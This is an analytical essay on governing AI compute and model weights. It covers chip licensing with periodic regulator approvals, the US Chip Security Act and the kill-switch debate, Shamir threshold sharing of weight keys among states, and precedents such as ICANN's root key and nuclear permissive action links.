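Suppose a developer from country A trains a model on 10,000 chips in country B. The chips come from country D and contain the public key of a regulator in country C, and the regulator must sign a new approval every Monday. If each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster completes about 2.4 × 10²⁴ a week. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The cluster would pass that level early in the fifth week, so the developer needs five approvals to reach it.

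| Who can halt the run | How | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator in C | Refuses the next approval | Within a week |
| Operator, or state B | Cuts the power | At once |
| Developer, or state A through an order to it | Stops the job | At once |
| Chip maker, or state D through an order to it | Withholds replacement chips and firmware | Slowly, unless it also signs the licences |

If C decides on a Tuesday to stop the training, the cluster can still run for six days and complete another 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Daily approvals would reduce that to about 3.5 × 10²³ at most, but a one-day fault in C's signing service would then stop the cluster.

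If C refuses the third approval, the chips stop, but the developer keeps the latest checkpoint. Suppose the developer also has 5,000 older chips, half as fast, that need no licence. It can move the checkpoint to them and reach 10²⁵ operations in about 60 days instead of 15, so C's refusal delays the model by six or seven weeks. If C did not know about the older chips, it might believe that it had stopped the run.

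Chips without full on-chip controls will be common for years. Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Even if the work had begun in April 2026, the controls would not have covered most of the world's AI computing before late 2031. A register of existing chips could partly make up for the missing controls, and physical inspections need no new technology.

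Weekly signatures would also miss small runs unless attested reports tied each approval to a particular program and dataset. Adapting a finished model usually takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train it originally. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the example cluster could do this in under seven hours, within any approved week. Developers can also divide training among sites. By April 2026, start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though nobody knew whether this method could keep up with frontier training.

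Hardware attacks are less of a threat to chip licensing than to stored weights. A host that breaks into one protected machine may get the whole model, whereas a developer that disables the licence on one chip in a cluster of 10,000 unlocks only that chip. Ansari similarly argues that even a state could not plausibly open and alter thousands of chips one by one, and that it matters more for governance hardware to leave evidence of tampering than to be unbreakable. This is persuasive for attacks on individual chips, but it would not apply to a stolen signing key or a flaw in the licence check, either of which could unlock every chip at once.

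### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring the simplest of these controls. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The bill would require makers of advanced AI chips to help determine whether exported chips have reached China or another forbidden destination.

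The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its central provision, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The department would choose whether the mechanism is software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Options include a location signal from the chip and periodic inspections. Rehman objects that a company expecting an inspection can move the evidence first, so inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice. That criticism seems right, and the flaw would be easy to fix.

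The duty to secure chips that move within a foreign country is a strong claim of home-state authority. An operator in B could sell a server to its neighbour and still come under an American rule because of where the chip came from. But the wording seems to leave out chips already abroad that stay with their owner. The bill also gives the United States no power to approve training. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft it examined prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and left more invasive enforcement for later study.

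As of 4 December 2026 the Act was not yet law. Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) that senators planned to add it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. A scandal involving NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, increased the pressure in November. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed attaching the three bills. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), he was the last lawmaker whose agreement the plan needed, and the final text was due within days. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave a chance of up to 65 per cent that at least a couple of the chip measures under discussion would pass.

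Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the Act, plans a bill in 2027 that would go further. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. That would bring expiring licences, or something close to them, into American law.

### Kill switches and back doors

One of the chip industry's two objections to such laws is that tracking may not be feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, NVIDIA representatives told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not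 respond to requests for comment. The claim that tracking is infeasible is now weak, because NVIDIA requires some of its customers to run tracking software.

The objection to kill switches is more serious. In August 2025 NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He denied that NVIDIA's chips contain any of these and argued that building them in would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit. Some politicians had compared a kill switch to the feature that lets people find or wipe a lost phone. Reber replied that the phone's owner controls that feature and can choose not to use it.

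Reber is right that a universal off-switch would be dangerous. Anyone who stole the signing key or found a flaw in the circuit might be able to disable hospitals' and banks' computers as well as a rival's training cluster. His argument is much weaker against a location check that cannot turn anything off. NVIDIA has also weakened his distinction by making Fleet Intelligence mandatory for some foreign customers, although it is still software and nobody has reported that it can disable a GPU.

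China had raised the same issue as a buyer of the chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, which the company had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had described tracking and remote shutdown as mature technologies. It published no technical evidence, and NVIDIA denied that its chips gave anyone a way to control them remotely.

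Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so its accusation is poor evidence that a back door exists. But NVIDIA could not easily disprove the accusation, because a buyer cannot inspect billions of transistors and has to rely on the maker's word. The American bill was still only a proposal when it gave the Chinese regulator a reason to ask about back doors.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the larger risk for Washington, that compulsory tracking could drive foreign buyers away from American technology and leave the United States with safeguards on chips that fewer people use. China can turn to its domestic industry, but most countries have none and would find it hard to stop buying American chips. Their governments have more to gain by demanding a say in who signs the licences and on what grounds anyone may refuse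 to sign.

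## Keys shared between states

Governments that want a say in how others use a closed model could each hold part of the key to its weights. In the four-state example, the custodian in C decides alone whether the copy in B may start, so everyone else has to trust one company and the state that can give it orders. If five states each held a part and any three parts were enough to use the key, no single state could leak or destroy it.

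### How to split a secret

The standard method is the threshold scheme from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), which splits a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing. The paper starts with the example of eleven scientists who want to lock up documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

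The simplest version works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three states should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 5, and calculates f(x) = 7 + 5x for each state. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after dividing by 11 is kept.

| State | x | 7 + 5x | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
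| First | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 17 | 6 |
| Third | 3 | 22 | 0 |

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0, which no state receives. If the first two states compare shares, they see that the line rises by 5 between x = 1 and x = 2. Its value at x = 0 is therefore 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

The first state alone knows only that the line passes through 1 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would fit if the slope were 1, and a secret of 7 would fit if it were 5. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the slope was chosen at random, so all eleven remain equally likely no matter how much computing power the state has. Cutting a key in half would be less secure, because someone with one half would only have to guess the other.

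Real schemes use a prime number larger than the key. To require three shares for recovery, they use a parabola instead of a line. Each share is about as long as the key, so five states could share control of a terabyte of weights by storing roughly 32 bytes each.

Whoever creates the shares in this way sees the whole key and could keep a copy. States that distrust the developer would want to generate the key jointly, so that nobody ever has all of it. Threshold methods for doing this exist, according to *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, a project page from the US standards agency NIST.

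### Shares or signatures

States can also share control without splitting a key. Each state keeps its own complete signing key, and the key service releases the weight key only after it receives enough valid signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes this approach for updating the rules on an AI chip. The device accepts an update once it has valid signatures from enough different signers.

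Under this arrangement, the weight key still exists in one piece inside the key service, so anyone who breaks into the service can take it without any signatures. If the key were split, a thief would have to steal shares from several countries. But signatures record which states approved a release, which Shamir's method does not do, because it reconstructs the same key whichever states take part. A treaty would probably need that record, so its members might reasonably use both methods, with each state signing a request before contributing its share.

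Some machine also has to combine the shares. Shamir imagines a company whose cheque-signing machine accepts cards from any three executives, rebuilds the signing key, uses it and destroys it. He says the machine needs no protection against inspection because it holds no secret beforehand. But it does hold the whole key while it is working. If five states sent their shares to a machine that B had altered, B could copy the key and use it from then on without the other four.

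NIST describes a way around this, in which each holder does part of the calculation with its own share of the key and nobody ever reassembles the key. The field is still young, and NIST (2026) was inviting researchers to submit reference schemes in January. The method works very well for signatures because anyone may see the result. Decrypting weights is different because the machine that runs the model needs the decrypted weights.

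The five states therefore still need attested hardware, or a building they all trust. Sharing the key does help protect against a single corrupted verifier, because each state can run its own verifier and withhold its share if the machine's report looks wrong. A report forged with a stolen chip key, as in *TEE.fail*, could still pass all five verifiers.

### Splitting the model instead

States could also divide the model so that no machine ever has all of it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term "shared model governance" for arrangements in which training or use requires every party's agreement. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving each party a different part of the weights, and tested how much training someone missing a part would need to recover the original performance.

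Recovery was harder for models trained by trial and error in games than for image classifiers. The type and position of the missing weights affected recovery more than their number. Five states that each took a fifth of the weights might therefore have very unequal power. Unlike one of Shamir's shares, a piece of a model is useful to a holder with enough computing power to train a replacement for the rest.

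A participant might also collect different pieces over time. The system in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) prevents this by changing the pieces as it runs, so that only pieces from the same moment work together. It assumes that the whole effort takes far more computing power than any participant has. That is plausible for a crowd of small contributors, but a group of states could easily include one that owns most of the chips.

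### Three rules for five states

Suppose five states share control of the copy in B. They could let it start unless a state objects, require three approvals, or require all five. Any one state can block the start under the first rule or the last, but it has to object under the first, while failing to respond is enough under the last.

| Rule | Who can block | Who can collude | If a member leaves or loses its share |
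|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless one state objects | Any one state, if its objection arrives | The key service's operator and B, by ignoring objections | It loses its say and the others carry on |
| Three of five must approve | Any three states | Any three, against the other two | The other four can still use the key, and so can three if a second share is lost |
| All five must approve | Any one state | Only all five together | Nobody can use the key again, unless there is a backup |

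The rule based on objections needs a key service that holds the complete key, because splitting the key provides no way to register an objection. B could defeat the rule by cutting the cable before an objection arrived. The states could respond by requiring a regular message from each member to keep the model running, but then any member could stop the model by staying silent, so the rule would again require unanimity.

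Requiring three of five shares is a sensible protection against loss and theft, because the key survives the loss of any two shares and a thief who steals two learns nothing about it. Whether the rule protects the member states from each other depends on who they are. If three of them belong to one military alliance, those three can reconstruct the key without the other two's consent. Shamir also describes weighted schemes, in which a company's president gets three shares and each vice-president gets two. States could likewise give more shares to whoever pays for the chips.

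A state that leaves takes its share with it, and nobody can prove that it has destroyed every copy. The remaining members can issue new shares of the same secret. In the small example, they could change the line to 7 + 2x, which gives new shares of 9, 0 and 2. Combining the first state's old share, 1, with the second state's new share, 0, would then give a secret of 2 instead of 7. But old shares still work with each other, so under a three-of-five rule the departed state could recover the key with two members that had secretly kept theirs. Re-encrypting the weights under a new key would protect only new copies.

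*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) studies similar voting rules for governments that jointly control what AI chips may do. Aarne and Petrie start with unanimous approval of every change. This protects each government from the others, but a new restriction then passes only if the government least worried about the risk agrees. Approvals would expire, for example after three months, so that everyone had to install the latest rules.

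Expiry makes blackmail possible. If talks fail, every chip locks, and a government that has found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules without changing them. But with only three governments, two could still threaten the third. A government that had agreed to stricter rules might also help sign a secret extension of the old ones for use in a hidden data centre.

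A key-sharing agreement could require all five states to approve new software but only three to renew permission for a model that is already running. A hospital in B could then keep using the model even if one state refused to renew. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto over changes anyway, because the others could otherwise write rules that targeted them. They suggest that smaller states could act as a bloc with a single signature.

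### Nine founders and a divided key

The most detailed proposal for splitting the key to weights is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought. It describes a joint effort to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts among the founders, and decryption would need two-thirds of them. A newsletter version with footnotes, *An international project to develop AGI*, names Shamir's method as one way to do this.

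The aim is to stop the United States from taking over the project once it succeeds. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them. If each of the nine founders held one equal share of the key, however, any six of the others could decrypt the weights without US consent, which the treaty would forbid. The drafters would have to give the United States more shares or accept that risk.

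The location of the computers is a bigger problem. Half of them would be in the United States, so an American government that seized a running data centre might find readable weights in memory, however many states shared the key. Forethought adds kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use, but doubts that the American government would accept them. In the footnoted version, it suggests a milder alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

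Forethought presents all this as unfinished work that it does not plan to pursue, and the United States would agree only after an unusual political shift. Some shared institutions could come sooner. *Beyond Training* suggests that treaty members could set up joint certification authorities and recognise each other's attestations. This would not require sharing anyone's weights, and each state would depend less on a single foreign chip maker's verification service.

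### Why the proposals return to guarded buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, examines how rival governments could check every running copy of a model. The governments would first have to know where all the copies were. One option is to encrypt the weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them, but Scher and Thiergart think physical attacks on the chips would probably defeat this.

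Another option is to run a small but essential part of the model, perhaps one layer, in a monitored data centre and the rest elsewhere. Every answer would then require computation at the monitored site, which could stop the model immediately, something a key holder cannot do. But someone might train a substitute for the missing part, the danger that Martic and colleagues studied.

Scher and Thiergart still prefer to keep the weights in a few monitored places, secured against both the developer's own staff and the host country. They estimate that this security would take one to five years to develop. They also recommend building AI data centres away from military bases, because governments will not let foreign inspectors move freely around a base. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly proposes a mutually verified data centre for sensitive checks and special verification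 hardware in other data centres.

The scheme therefore depends on location again. The members must choose a country, agree on who guards the site and decide what happens if the host sends in its army. The divided key still prevents any member from starting an encrypted copy at an unapproved site without help from the others. But it does not stop the host from attacking the approved site, at least until someone builds a sealed device such as the secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues propose.

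### The internet's root key

The internet already has a key that people from many countries help to control. The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses, and its DNSSEC extensions add signatures that let computers detect forged answers. Those signatures lead back to one root key. ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps it in hardware security modules at two sites, one in Virginia and one in California.

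ICANN uses the key at filmed ceremonies, usually four times a year. Under the design it adopted in 2010, each site has seven volunteers from outside ICANN, and at least three of them must take part. Each volunteer has a metal key to a box containing a smart card that helps activate the module. Another seven volunteers hold shares for recovering a backup.

Physical control of the site has mattered more than this design suggests. In February 2020 a locksmith drilled through a safe that would not open. During the pandemic, volunteers could attend ICANN's ceremonies only remotely, so in April 2020 some posted their metal keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. Everyone appears to have acted honestly, but for a while the people at the site had nearly everything they needed to act alone. The volunteers are most useful as witnesses who would notice a suspicious ceremony and could refuse to help.

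The volunteers who hold smart cards have no legal authority over the internet's names. ICANN answers to American courts, wherever the volunteers live. If the United States forced ICANN to misuse the key, the rest of the world could eventually stop trusting it. ICANN replaced the key in October 2018 and scheduled the next change for 11 October 2026. It reported that more than 95 per cent of the reporting servers already recognised the new key. Withdrawing trust would not remedy the theft of model weights, because a stolen copy would keep working.

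### American warheads on allied bases

NATO's nuclear arrangements put the host country's forces much closer to the weapons. Between 1959 and 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American-built Thor missiles in eastern England. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either government could refuse. Legal title matched the two keys fairly closely, since Britain owned the missiles and the United States owned the warheads.

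The arrangement was only as strong as the protection around the American key. In 1960 Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, went with members of Congress to bases in Europe where allied aircraft carried American bombs. He remembered a lone young American sentry guarding loaded planes. The United States clearly owned the bombs, but the host's soldiers could have overpowered the sentry in seconds.

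In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in NATO. These locks inside the weapon prevent it from being armed without a code, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Permissive action links are probably the closest precedent for encrypted weights on a foreign server, since in both cases the host can hold the weapon or the weights without being able to use them.

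The locks were meant to give American forces time to recover or destroy a stolen weapon. They do not reduce the host's control over the base. The United States is widely believed to keep nuclear bombs at Incirlik air base in Turkey. After the failed coup there in July 2016, the Turkish authorities cut off the base's outside electricity supply for almost a week and arrested its Turkish commander. American troops were still there to guard the bombs. The developer in A would normally have no troops beside its server in B, so its encryption and tamper protection would have to hold out for much longer.

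### Soviet warheads in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, along with the missiles and bombers to deliver them. Moscow kept the launch codes. An agreement that December required Russia's president to get the consent of Ukraine's leader, among others, before using the weapons. But Ukraine had no dependable technical means of blocking a launch made without that consent.

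Ukraine had the territory, the bases and, from 1992, the loyalty of many of the troops. It claimed to own the warheads, while Russia claimed them as the Soviet Union's nuclear successor. Moscow's codes stopped Ukraine from using the weapons immediately but did not settle who owned them. By some estimates, Ukraine would have needed 12 to 18 months to gain full operational control. It had engineers who had built Soviet missiles, but it would have struggled to maintain the warheads and would have faced intense pressure from both Russia and the United States.

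Possessing the warheads still gave Ukraine something to bargain with. In January 1994 it agreed to send them to Russia in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations, among other benefits. That December, Russia, the United States and Britain also gave it security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia broke its assurances in 2014 by seizing Crimea.

State B would have less to bargain with than Ukraine did if it held only encrypted weights, because a warhead contains valuable uranium even if nobody can detonate it, while an encrypted file is useless without the key. But B would gain more by breaking the protection, since it could then copy the model onto as many machines as it had chips for. It could also work on the server in secret, whereas Ukraine would have had to rebuild the controls of a nuclear arsenal while other countries watched.
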